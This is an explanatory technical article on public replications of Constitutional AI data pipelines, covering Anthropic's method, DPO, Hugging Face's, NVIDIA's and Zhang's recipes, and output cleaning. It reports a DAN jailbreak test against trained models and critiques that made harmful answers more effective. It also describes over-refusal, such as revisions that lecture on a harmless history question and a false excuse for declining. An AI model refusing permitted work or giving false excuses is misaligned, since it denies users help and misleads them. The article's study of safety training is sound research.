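# Open replications and released datasets of constitutional data pipelines

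## What a constitutional data pipeline is and what could be copied

Constitutional AI is a method of training a language model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. A language model does much of the work that human annotators would otherwise do. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the method in *Constitutional AI* (December 2022). A constitutional data pipeline is the procedure that turns a constitution into training examples. A model criticises, rewrites, generates or rates text according to the principles, and developers train a model on the result.

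The method grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to chat with a model and choose between two answers at each turn. A second model, called a reward model, then learned to predict those choices by giving each answer a score. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot generates answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

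This worked, but it had two drawbacks that the December paper aimed to fix. Nobody can read tens of thousands of labels and summarize what a model will learn from them. The crowdworkers had also rewarded evasive answers, so the model tended to give stock refusals to sensitive questions.

### One request through both stages

The supervised stage starts from a model that Anthropic had trained only to be helpful. In the paper's example, a user wants help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model agrees and recommends an invented app. The pipeline then adds a fixed instruction to point out anything harmful or illegal in that answer. The model writes in its critique that the hacking would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. After another instruction to rewrite the answer, the model advises against the hacking and mentions the legal trouble. The pipeline drops the critique and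 keeps the original request with the new answer.

Bai and colleagues ran this loop four times on each of 182,831 requests, producing about 731,000 revisions. Each time, they drew one of 16 principles at random, each consisting of a critique instruction and a rewriting instruction. They mixed the revisions with ordinary helpful answers to keep the model useful, then trained a fresh pretrained model on the mixture using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example answers.

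The critiques were often inaccurate, but the first revision usually removed most of the harm, and later revisions changed less. When the researchers skipped the critique and asked directly for a revision, their large models did about as well but their small models did worse, which matters for anyone repeating the work on a small model.

The paper does not continue the wifi example into the reinforcement stage, but the procedure would work as follows. The fine-tuned model answers the request twice. Suppose one answer is a bare refusal and the other explains the problem and suggests asking the neighbour for the password. A separate model is given the conversation, the two answers labelled A and B, and one principle drawn from a second list of 16. One of these principles is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The pipeline then takes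 the probability this model assigns to each letter and normalises the two. If A gets 0.2 and B gets 0.6, the label is 0.75 in favour of B. These graded labels worked much better than a plain yes or no.

Later work calls a model in this role a judge model, meaning a language model prompted to rate or compare answers. A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. Anthropic trained a reward model on 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human-labelled comparisons for helpfulness, then ran reinforcement learning against it.

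Crowdworkers found the resulting model less harmful than equally helpful models trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and it was almost never evasive. With too much training, it became harsh or added reassurances that the user was "valid, valued, and cared for".

The model that wrote the answers in the comparisons was also the starting point for reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues suspected that this helped, because the reward model had learned from the kind of answer it would have to score. Answers sampled from the model being trained, or from a recent version of it, are called on-policy data. This matters for public datasets because a downloaded dataset is usually off-policy, meaning that other models wrote it.

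### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute and is often unstable, and several public replications replace it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the usual goal of getting a high reward without drifting far from a reference model. It shows that, for any given reward, the reward of an answer equals a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between the best model's probability of giving that answer and the reference model's, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

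They combined this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard assumption under which the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers share the prompt, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss, a quantity for training to make small, that needs only the two language models and the pairs:

$$\text{loss} = -\operatorname{mean}_{\mathcal{D}}\,\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w) - g(y_l)\,]\big), \qquad \text{where}\quad g(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

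- $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one (w for "win", l for "lose").
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset of preference pairs, and "mean" stands for the average over it.
- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$; $\theta$ stands for its adjustable parameters.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model as it stood after SFT.
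- $g(y)$ compares the two models on one answer: it is above 0 if training has made the answer more likely and below 0 if training has made it less likely.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly the reference model holds the new one back.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\log$ is the natural logarithm.

At the start the two models are identical, so $g$ is 0 for both answers and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If $\beta$ = 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen wifi answer and halves that of the rejected one, the input to $\sigma$ rises from 0 to about 0.139 and the loss falls to about 0.626. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round get the most weight in each update. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate. The loss depends only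 on the gap between $g(y_w)$ and $g(y_l)$, so it can also fall while the chosen answer becomes less likely, provided that the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor.

The derivation assumes that the pairs came from the reference model. If they came from elsewhere, as in most downloaded datasets, Rafailov and colleagues advise fine-tuning on the chosen answers first, which narrows the mismatch.

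### Two chat benchmarks

Most of the replications report helpfulness on one of two tests, both scored by a judge model. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) introduced one of them, MT-Bench, in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. It has 80 two-turn questions, and GPT-4 marks each turn out of 10. They acknowledge that it largely neglects safety. GPT-4 already scored 8.99 in 2023, so the test now separates small models better than strong ones.

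AlpacaEval measures how often a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo prefers a model's answers to those of a fixed baseline model, over 805 instructions. The judge favors long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) raised one model's win rate from 22.9% to 64.3% by telling it to be detailed instead of concise. Their corrected version estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. With this correction, the same change in prompt raised the win rate only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

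### What Anthropic published

The paper prints all 32 principles. It also links to a GitHub repository with principles, few-shot prompts (worked examples that show a model what a critique or revision looks like), evaluation questions and sample answers.

The requests came from separate datasets, which Anthropic had begun to release in April 2022 with the helpfulness part of its human preference data, HH-RLHF (HH for helpful and harmless). That September, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) added 38,961 red-team attacks, conversations in which crowdworkers tried to make a model misbehave. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports using preference data with 42,000 comparisons for harmlessness and 44,000 for helpfulness.

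| Part of the 2022 pipeline | What Anthropic released |
|---|---|
| Principles: 16 for revising, 16 for comparing | All, in the paper |
| Few-shot prompts | Yes, in the paper and on GitHub |
| 42,496 human-written red-team requests | Red-team conversations, through HH-RLHF |
| 140,335 model-written red-team requests | Not among the listed releases |
| About 731,000 revisions | Samples only |
| 182,831 AI-labelled comparisons | Not among the listed releases |
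| Models of up to about 52 billion parameters | Not among the listed releases |

The pipeline's inputs were public, but its output was not. A replication can take the requests from HH-RLHF and ignore the harmlessness labels, which are the human judgements that Constitutional AI was meant to do without. The requests are skewed, because about 50 of the 324 crowdworkers Ganguli and colleagues recruited wrote roughly 80% of the attacks.

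Bai and colleagues chose their principles for research, in what they call a fairly ad hoc way. Much more can be copied now, because Anthropic has released *Claude's Constitution* (2026) under a CC0 licence, which allows any use. Azar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that the company uses the document directly in training, both to make synthetic data and to rank responses, but readers still cannot see the data that Anthropic makes from it.

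### Three things that "replication" can mean

Repeating a recipe means following its published steps with whatever models are available. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, did this with Llama 3-8B, which is less than a sixth the size of the largest model in Anthropic's 2022 work. Harmlessness rose and helpfulness fell somewhat, much as in the original, but the final model also showed clear degeneration. Because Zhang used a smaller model and replaced reinforcement learning with DPO, this result is evidence about how well the recipe works under other conditions, not a refutation of the original finding.

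Releasing a dataset means publishing the generated text itself, so that others can inspect, repair and train on it. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, published its critique-and-revision conversations in 2024. Many projects don't publish their generated text. *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* (2026) comes with its constitutions, prompts and code, but not the generated training data or the trained adapters (small sets of weights added by fine-tuning). Anyone with the hardware can rerun the scripts, but the model will usually generate different text. If the second result then disagrees with the first, it is hard to tell whether the data or the training caused the difference.

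Reproducing a result, the strictest of the three, means getting the same finding again from the same or nearly the same materials. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) comes close. It reruns comparisons from Li and colleagues' study of training on documents about a model's intended behaviour. This was possible because Li and colleagues had released trained models, though part of the training data had to be reconstructed. Outsiders cannot do even this for the central result of 2022, which depends on unreleased models and on more than 18,000 comparisons by crowdworkers.

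Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, make all three easier. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) explains that the downloaded parameters stay fixed, so a later researcher can run the identical version. But open weights do not imply open data, and many recent pipelines still rely on a closed model to write or judge their text. In those pipelines, the released dataset may be the only part that stays the same.

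### Four kinds of public pipeline

Critique and revision continues the supervised stage of Anthropic's 2022 pipeline. In a recent example, *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) used Hermes-3-405B, an open-weight model far larger than Anthropic's original, to criticise and rewrite a small model's answers.

A shorter method is to put the principles in the prompt and ask a model for a good answer directly. Developers then remove the principles and train on the remaining prompt and answer, so that the model being trained learns to behave as if it had been given the principles. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes such a pipeline. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b answered questions with a constitution in its prompt, and the researchers kept only the answers and reasoning that were consistent with the constitution.

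Other pipelines use a judge model to rate answers against principles without revising the answers, as in the reinforcement learning stage of the 2022 Constitutional AI paper. Developers can use the ratings directly as a reward or convert them into preference pairs, as they do with UltraFeedback, the most influential of the released datasets.

The newest approach trains on documents about a constitution instead of on conversations. The documents describe the rules in various settings, and developers often use them for midtraining, which is continued training between pretraining and instruction tuning. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a model drafted each document, criticised it and rewrote it once, the same loop that older pipelines applied to conversations. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) used a 2026 revision of Claude's constitution, which is about 34,000 tokens long (tokens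 are the word fragments that models read). As a control, it also used a second set of documents, built by nearly the same pipeline from an invented handbook on careful work with no ethical content. This lets the researchers separate the effect of the constitution from the effect of extra training on similar prose.

Developers also combine these methods. In the pipeline of *It's Just a Small Weapon*, the model trains on documents about the constitution, then on answers written with the constitution in the prompt, and finally on a judge's verdicts, through reinforcement learning. If a model trained this way behaves well, its behaviour alone does not show which of the three datasets was responsible.

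## Reproducing critique and revision with an open model

Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* is a recipe for constitutional training that uses only open-weight models. The team generated a dataset, cai-conversation-harmless, trained several models on it and released the results in February 2024. The recipe is built around Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, so its scores are now mainly of historical interest. But other people have continued to train on the dataset, and a shortcut the team took in building it affects everyone who does.

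### From a harmful request to a revised answer

Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, a chat model from the French company Mistral, generated all the text. It followed instructions well and had few safeguards, which suited the pipeline because the model has to produce harmful answers before it can correct them. Anthropic used its helpful-only model for the same purpose in 2022.

Hugging Face extracted requests, such as one for English swear words, from the harmless subset of HH-RLHF, which has about 42,600 training examples. Mistral wrote a new answer to each request. For each answer, the pipeline drew a pair of critique and revision instructions from Anthropic's constitution, and Mistral followed them in turn. With one pair, Mistral had to check whether its answer contained anything unsuitable for young children and then write a more age-appropriate version.

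For each request, the model wrote a first answer, a critique and a revision, nearly 128,000 pieces of text in all. Hugging Face generated them with llm-swarm, a tool it wrote to start copies of a model across a computing cluster, spread the requests among them and shut them down at the end. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic generated much more text. They used more than four times as many requests and put each through four rounds of critique and revision, while Hugging Face used one.

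With only one round of critique and revision, the pipeline is more likely to miss a relevant principle. *Contextual Constitutional AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that not every principle is relevant to every request. For example, one of Anthropic's critique instructions is to check whether an answer is misogynistic or otherwise gender-biased. If the pipeline draws that instruction for a request about burglary, Mistral may find nothing to criticise. If a quarter of the principles fit a given request, one draw has a 25% chance of finding a fitting principle, while four draws have a 68% chance of finding at least one.

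Given only the principles, Mistral sometimes opened its revisions with phrases like "sure, here is a revised response", which make no sense to a user who never saw the first version. The team therefore gave Mistral few-shot demonstrations, and made new ones instead of using Anthropic's because the underlying models were so different.

In one demonstration, a user asks for ways to prank a boss, and the assistant lists ten, many of them involving fake emails or documents. The critique describes the harm they could do, and the revision explains in two sentences why pranks can hurt people, without suggesting any harmless ones. A model that copies this example will tend to answer borderline requests with a short lecture, so the demonstrations may have shaped the tone of the dataset as much as the principles did.

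Mistral's critiques sometimes did not identify answers that broke the principles. Hugging Face found that the method needs a good system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), output cleaning, or few-shot demonstrations, especially with small models.

### One row as two kinds of training data

In one example, a user asks how to steal an iPhone from an Apple store. The table shows where each piece of text ends up.

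| Text | Content | Use in SFT | Use in DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | How to steal an iPhone from the Apple store | Prompt | Prompt |
| First answer | A numbered plan that starts with choosing which model to steal | Not used | Rejected answer |
| Critique | Mistral's check of the plan against a principle | Not used | Not used |
| Revision | A reminder that stealing is unethical and illegal | Answer to imitate | Chosen answer |

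Any of the 42,600 rows could be used in either training stage. The team split them into two halves of about 21,300, one for each stage, so the second stage trains the model on new requests.

### The shortcut: the revision always wins

Hugging Face left out the step in which a judge model compares two new answers from the fine-tuned model. Its preference pairs always use the revision as the chosen answer and Mistral's first answer as the rejected one. In *Training a Constitutional AI model using Hugging Face*, Moodley and Kapros (2025) call this a "handy cheat".

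The Hugging Face dataset saves a lot of work, because building 21,300 pairs with Anthropic's method would take 42,600 new answers and 21,300 judgements. Anthropic's comparisons also can't be made until the fine-tuned model exists. Both halves of the Hugging Face dataset are ready before any training starts, so someone with a different model can download them and start training.

The drawback is that the quality of each pair depends on its critique. If the critique of the iPhone answer misses the theft, for example, the revision will be much the same plan. If the row is in the SFT half, the model learns to give that plan. If it is in the preference half, both answers are harmful, and training favors whatever small change of wording the revision made. If the revision repeats the first answer word for word, $g(y_w)$ and $g(y_l)$ in the DPO loss are always equal, and the pair has no effect.

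The pipeline can also make the opposite mistake. Some requests in HH-RLHF are fairly innocent, and the pipeline revises Mistral's first answer even when it is fine. Under the principle about young children, a plain list of swear words could become a polite refusal, which the dataset would then mark as better. A judge might have preferred the list or, with graded labels like Anthropic's, rated the two answers nearly equal, but the Hugging Face dataset counts every pair as a certain win for the revision. A model trained on many such pairs may learn to refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal.

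The shortcut also makes leftover phrases more harmful. If many revisions opened with "sure, here is a revised response" and no first answer did, that phrase would separate chosen answers from rejected ones more reliably than any difference in ethics, and DPO would make the phrase more likely. This is a good reason to clean the revisions before building pairs from them, even if the phrases seem trivial.

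The pairs are also off-policy. Mistral-7B-Instruct wrote both answers, but DPO starts from a model that has been trained to imitate revisions and probably writes few answers like the rejected ones. Much of the DPO training may therefore lower the probability of answers that were already unlikely.

### Mixing in ordinary conversation

In the first training stage, the team fine-tuned the base version of Mistral 7B, which had no chat training, on varying shares of the constitutional data and all of UltraChat, a large collection of AI-written conversations. For DPO, they combined the constitutional pairs with a binarized version of UltraFeedback, which has one chosen and one rejected answer per prompt and covers general helpfulness.

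The SFT model trained without constitutional data scored about 6.25 on MT-Bench. Adding 15% of the constitutional dataset raised the score to about 6.38, and larger shares raised it further. The DPO models' scores varied more, but Hugging Face found no evidence of a significant loss of helpfulness in those models either.

Many researchers would have expected a fall, because safety training can make a model less useful, an effect known as the alignment tax. Hugging Face attributes the rise to Mistral-7B-Instruct, which was already a strong chat model and passed on some of its helpfulness to the models trained on its revisions. If so, the gain came from imitating a strong model and had little to do with the principles. Training on the same number of Mistral's answers to ordinary requests would have tested this, but the team did not report that comparison.

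Hugging Face gives the number of examples behind the gain as about 32,000, or 15% of the dataset. This cannot be right, because the whole SFT half has only 21,300. In a public copy of the data-mixing function that Hugging Face (2023) wrote for its training recipes, the function multiplies each fraction by the length of that dataset's training split. A setting of 0.15 therefore selects 3,195 rows, and 32,000 is almost certainly a typo for 3,200.

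The correction makes the result harder to interpret. The version of UltraChat in the recipe has roughly 200,000 conversations, so the constitutional examples made up less than 2% of the mix, not about 14%. A rise of 0.13 on an 80-question test is small, and with so few added examples, some of it could be noise. The further rise with larger shares suggests at least part of the first gain was real.

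The function takes rows from the beginning of each dataset and shuffles them only afterwards, so a small fraction is not a random sample if the rows are ordered. Equal fractions also give unequal amounts when the datasets differ in size. Moodley and Kapros set the fraction to 0.05 for both datasets in SFT, which gives about nine UltraChat conversations for every constitutional one.

Their rerun shows that the recipe needs little compute once the data exists. They trained SmolLM2-1.7B-Instruct, a much smaller model, on a single GPU with 24 GB of memory. To make the training fit, they used QLoRA, which compresses the model's parameters and trains only a small set of added weights. On reduced data, SFT took a little over an hour and DPO about an hour and a quarter. They left evaluation of the resulting model to a later post, so this run shows only that the recipe works on modest hardware.

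### Ten requests and a jailbreak

The team tested safety with ten requests kept out of training, including one about poisoning someone and one about stealing a neighbour's pet. They counted how often each model avoided undesirable content, and called this a "vibes based evaluation". They repeated the test with DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a jailbreak prompt that tells the model to play a character with no rules, and with a system prompt that tells the model to avoid harmful answers.

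| Model | Request alone | With safety prompt | With DAN | With DAN and safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional, SFT only | 10/10 | 10/10 | 5/10 | 7/10 |
| Constitutional, SFT and DPO | 10/10 | 10/10 | 5/10 | 7/10 |
| Baseline, SFT and DPO | 5/10 | 4/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |

Ten requests can reveal only large differences, but the gap between the constitutional models and the baseline is large. Training helped far more than the safety prompt, which gave the baseline no benefit. Hugging Face found that the prompt mostly led the baseline to add a few cautious words to an answer that was still harmful. The constitutional models also did better under the jailbreak, though they complied half the time. A variant trained to refuse sarcastically resisted the jailbreak somewhat more often.

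The two constitutional models have identical scores in every column, so DPO added nothing to SFT on this test. That fits the suspicion that the model had already mostly stopped writing answers like the rejected ones, although the models had no room to improve their scores on the plain requests. The test also contained no harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would have scored ten out of ten.

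### What the DPO training record shows

Hugging Face also published a model card, a page documenting a released model, for its DPO model. The card, *Mistral 7B Constitutional AI*, reports measurements for every 100 training steps. Each of the run's three passes through the data took about 4,150 steps of 16 pairs, or roughly 66,400 pairs. The constitutional half of the dataset contains at most 21,300 pairs, so at least two thirds of the pairs in each pass must have come from UltraFeedback, which covers general answer quality.

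The last two of the three training passes were probably unnecessary, judging by the loss and accuracy on held-out pairs. The held-out loss started close to log 2, the value for a model that has not yet changed, reached its lowest point of 0.503 just after the first pass, and climbed back to 0.633 by the end of the third. Over the same three passes, the loss on the training pairs fell to around 0.03. This is the usual sign of overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and gets worse at new ones. The share of held-out pairs that the model ranked correctly barely changed, going from about 66% after the first pass to 67% after the third.

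The record also shows the chosen answers becoming less likely during DPO. Between step 100 and the end of the run, their average log-probability fell from about −196 to −295, while that of the rejected answers fell from about −184 to −330. Training widened the gap by lowering the rejected answers further than the chosen ones. The probability that both lost went to other text, which the DPO loss does not directly control. This may be one cause of the degeneration that Zhang found in a similar replication.

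### NVIDIA's fuller version

Also in 2024, NVIDIA published a constitutional training tutorial for NeMo-Aligner, its software library for training chat models. It keeps the steps that Hugging Face dropped, in which a judge compares answers, a reward model learns from the judge's choices, and reinforcement learning follows. NVIDIA's *NeMo RL Documentation*, for a newer library, covers later training algorithms and much newer models.

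| Part of the pipeline | Bai and colleagues | Hugging Face | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that writes and revises | Anthropic's helpful-only model | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
| Requests | Human- and model-written | Harmless subset of HH-RLHF | Red-team subset of HH-RLHF |
| Answers in each pair | Two from the fine-tuned model | First answer and its revision | Two from the fine-tuned model |
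| Choice of the better answer | A separate model, using principles | Always the revision | Mixtral-8x7B, using principles |
| Helpfulness data in the second stage | Human comparisons | UltraFeedback | Human comparisons from HH-RLHF |
| Second-stage training | Reward model and reinforcement learning | DPO | Reward model and reinforcement learning |

In the first stage, NVIDIA fine-tunes the base version of Mistral 7B on Mistral-7B-Instruct's revisions, mixed with its own collection of instruction data.

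The tutorial differs most from Hugging Face's recipe in the second stage. The fine-tuned model writes several answers to each red-team request, with some randomness so that they differ. Mixtral-8x7B, a larger open-weight model from Mistral, then picks the answer that best follows the constitution in a multiple-choice question. This means Mixtral can catch problems that the first-stage critique missed. The pairs also contain answers that the model actually gives after SFT, so training can correct its remaining mistakes. Mixtral also makes mistakes, but a bad revision no longer automatically leads to a wrong choice.

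NVIDIA mixes these AI-labelled pairs with human judgements of helpfulness and trains a reward model on the result. It then trains the model with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much the model can change in each update, and adds a penalty for drifting from the starting point. This takes much more infrastructure than DPO because, besides the model in training and a frozen reference copy, PPO needs the reward model and a critic, which estimates how much reward an answer is likely to earn. The tutorial runs two sets of servers side by side for this step alone. Its judge runs on NVIDIA's hosted service, so users need an access key even though Mixtral's weights are public.

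NVIDIA's tutorial gives the commands for every step but no scores. The last command prompts the finished model with a question about how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, the example from the 2022 paper, but the tutorial does not include the reply. The tutorial is useful evidence of what the complete method involves on open-weight models, but not of how well a 7-billion-parameter model does with it. The two projects don't show whether the judge and the reinforcement learning are worth the extra effort, because Hugging Face measured only the version without them and NVIDIA reported no measurements.

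Such a pipeline can easily go wrong. In NVIDIA's development thread on GitHub, the engineers describe a fault in a converted copy of Mistral's tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. The copy did not correctly encode the marker required at the start of a text for Mistral models, so Mistral-7B-Instruct did not receive conversations in the format it was trained on. The engineers worked around this by using Hugging Face's tokenizer, while a reviewer argued for fixing the conversion.

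They also corrected a bug that could assign the same answer to both sides of a preference pair. A reward model learns nothing from such a pair, because the two scores are always equal. The script may still run with either fault, so someone who checks only that the pipeline finishes could miss both. Reading a few dozen finished pairs would expose the duplicated answers. The tokenizer fault is harder to spot, because the model may still write fluent answers that are only somewhat worse.

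## Choosing the generating model and cleaning its output

In critique and revision, the generating model writes every answer that the student model will imitate. If it fails to identify harm or writes repetitive text, the data will be bad even if the code works. Anthropic's largest model in 2022 had about 52 billion parameters, while most public replications use models with 7 to 9 billion. Researchers disagree about whether models of that size are capable enough for this task.

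### Zhang's replication with Llama 3-8B

In the April 2025 replication, Zhang first trained Meta's Llama 3-8B to follow instructions using Alpaca-GPT4, a public collection of GPT-4's answers. Zhang then ran critique and revision on harmful requests from HH-RLHF, which produced about 11,000 revised conversations, and used 10,000 of them for SFT.

The fine-tuned model next answered each request twice, and GPT-4o, a much stronger model from OpenAI, picked the less harmful answer. Zhang dropped the roughly 3% of pairs for which GPT-4o could not pick one. This left about 6,000 pairs, 5,000 of which were for DPO.

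In one of Zhang's examples, a harmless history question produces two training examples that favor not answering, one in each stage. A user asks which bank robbers in history were the most effective, and Llama gives a list that starts with John Dillinger. In its critique, Llama finds nothing offensive in the list but objects that the question glorifies criminals, and it replaces the list with a lecture on the severity of crime. In the second stage, GPT-4o picks an answer that declines because the question would take "an immense amount of research". That excuse is false, since Llama had answered the question without trouble before the training.

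| Measure | Before constitutional training | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate on HEx-PHI | 71% | 42% |
| MT-Bench, first turn | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| MT-Bench, second turn | 5.28 | 4.28 |
| MT-Bench, average | 6.05 | 5.46 |

HEx-PHI is a set of harmful requests, and the attack success rate is the share of them that a model answers harmfully. The paper's abstract mistakenly attributes this result to MT-Bench. More than four fifths of the loss on MT-Bench came in the second turn, possibly because the second question follows the model's own first answer, so a loop at the end of that answer stays in the conversation. The training mix may also have contributed, since Bai and colleagues and Hugging Face both added ordinary helpful answers to protect helpfulness, and Zhang describes no such addition.

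The final model sometimes got stuck in a loop at the end of an answer, repeatedly offering further help and wishing the user a great day with a smiley. Zhang found repeated emojis in many of the revisions in the SFT data. In Zhang's explanation, the model learned to repeat from these emojis and then began repeating whole sentences. Zhang argues that a larger model would have distinguished noise from content, and concludes that self-improvement is an emergent property, meaning an ability that small models lack and larger ones have. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) has since described the result as an effect of small model size.

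The repeated emojis are a plausible cause of the looping, but Zhang did not retrain Llama on clean revisions or train a larger model on the same dirty ones. Zhang reports the looping only in the final model. If the SFT model did not loop, DPO would be a more likely cause than the emojis.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar problem Meta had with DPO. The special token that ends an answer appears in both the chosen and the rejected text, so DPO pushes its probability both up and down. Meta suspected that this conflict was why its models repeated themselves at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. It left such tokens out of the loss and added a term that keeps the chosen answers likely. A model that has become worse at ending its answers would produce much the same endless goodbyes as one that has learned from emojis.

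The looping in Zhang's model is better described as degeneration than as "model collapse", Zhang's term for it. Model collapse usually refers to a slower process in which models train on their own output round after round and lose variety, and Zhang's model went through the pipeline only once. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates the slower process with a die. Ten rolls will include no 2 about 16% of the time, and if someone then reweights the die to match those rolls, it can never show a 2 again. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), every code model fell below its starting score over five rounds of training on its own output. Filtering the output changed how far the scores fell but did not stop them from falling.

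### Cleaning with a second model

In 2026, Zhang, in *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, tried the remedy that the first paper had proposed. GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, edited about 22,000 answers. Its instructions were to:

- reduce repeated sentences and closing pleasantries to one;
- delete emojis and stray non-English characters;
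- cut a final sentence that breaks off in the middle;
- repair the spacing and punctuation afterwards.

GPT-4o-mini had to preserve each answer's meaning and the strength of any refusal. GPT-4o later compares the edited answers, so if the cleaner had softened some refusals, the preference labels would partly reflect its edits. For the same reason, Zhang used separate requests for cleaning and judging, although one combined request would have cost about a third as much. Zhang doesn't report checking whether GPT-4o-mini followed these instructions. An easy check would be to run a refusal classifier on each answer before and after the edit.

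GPT-4o-mini cleaned the output twice. It first edited the revisions before SFT. The fine-tuned model could still produce loops, so GPT-4o-mini also edited both answers in every new pair before GPT-4o judged them. The resulting dataset has 9,844 training pairs and 985 test pairs.

The training curves look stable. During DPO, the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly rose from 32% to 68%. Entropy, which measures how spread out the model's next-token predictions are, fell only from 1.20 to 1.14. A model stuck in a loop is nearly certain of its next token, so a fall towards zero would have been a warning sign.

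The training curves cannot establish Zhang's claim that the run was free of collapse, because they cover training on text that GPT-4o-mini had already cleaned, and loops develop when the model writes at length on its own. Zhang also says the curves match the healthy part of those from the first replication, which ended with a looping model.

The follow-up gives no held-out scores for helpfulness, safety or repetition, though Zhang prepared all three tests and names them as the next step. Without those scores, the follow-up does not show that cleaning stopped the loops, that the model kept its gain in harmlessness, or that it lost less helpfulness. Even good scores would not have isolated the effect of cleaning, because there is no matching run without cleaning and the new run used about twice as many pairs as the old one. Zhang released both cleaned datasets and both trained models, so anyone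 can run the missing tests.

### Measuring repetition

Zhang's unused tests include three measures of repetition that need no judge model. The basic one is rep-n, the share of repeated n-grams, where an n-gram is a run of n consecutive words:

$$\text{rep-}n = 1 - \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

The invented sign-off "Good luck, have a great day, have a great day!" has ten words and so nine two-word runs. Three of these ("have a", "a great" and "great day") occur twice, which leaves six different ones. Rep-2 is therefore 1 − 6/9, or about 0.33. If "have a great day" appeared 20 times instead of twice, rep-2 would be about 0.93.

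Distinct-n also measures repetition, but a lower value means more of it, because distinct-n is usually the share of n-grams that are different. The tail-loop rate is the share of answers whose last sentence or last four words already appeared earlier in the answer. The invented sign-off counts as a tail loop because "have a great day" also appears before the end.

The tail-loop rate is the most useful of the three measures for Zhang's problem, because an average can hide a few terrible answers. If two answers in a hundred loop with a rep-2 of 0.93 and the other 98 have an ordinary 0.05, the average is only about 0.07, while the tail-loop rate is 2%. However, the tail-loop rate wrongly counts a song that ends on its refrain as a loop.

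### Deleting loops or training against them

DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers, so if cleaning removes loops from both answers in every pair, DPO never directly discourages looping. Some developers instead use looping answers as the rejected ones.

*DharmaOCR* (Cardoso, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) did this with models that transcribe scanned documents, and reduced degeneration by up to 87.6%. The final 7-billion-parameter model degenerated on 0.40% of the test and the 3-billion-parameter model on 0.20%. Transcription has one correct answer, so the method may work less well for open conversation.

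*One Byte, One Token* (2026) sampled 61,600 answers from a model with 27 billion parameters, and 11.9% of them ran to the length limit or repeated themselves heavily. DPO on 4,460 pairs reduced this to 7.7%, but the model's score on 300 school mathematics problems fell from 97.7% to 80.7%, and its average output tripled in length. Fine-tuning on the model's own clean answers before DPO restored the accuracy. A run with only 218 pairs increased the repetition.

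The same developers selected clean answers with simple rules. An answer had to stop by itself, contain no repeated sentence and have at most 3% repeated 8-grams. These rules cost almost nothing, and because they only keep or discard text, they can't turn a refusal into something else. GPT-4o-mini can repair a good answer with a bad ending, which a rule would discard. Zhang had planned to compare the two approaches but ran only the GPT-4o-mini version. Discarding is the safer choice for a replication that has more requests than it needs.

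### Missing the harm, or only adding a warning

A revision can be tidy but still harmful. In *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (March 2025), Chacón Menke and Phan tested critique and revision without training a model on the output. They used four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whose refusals they had removed, so that any improvement would come from the critique. Each model answered 90 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, 15 in each of six categories, then criticised and rewrote its answers.

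The two models based on Llama improved the most. R1-Llama, which had learned to reason step by step from DeepSeek's larger R1 model, removed all harmful content in several categories. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 improved much less, and some critiques suggested ways to make a harmful answer more effective.

Chacón Menke and Phan found two kinds of failure. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 mostly failed to detect the harm, so they had no basis for changing the answer. Llama 3.1 often detected the harm but added warnings instead of removing the harmful content. R1-Llama's remaining failures included both kinds.

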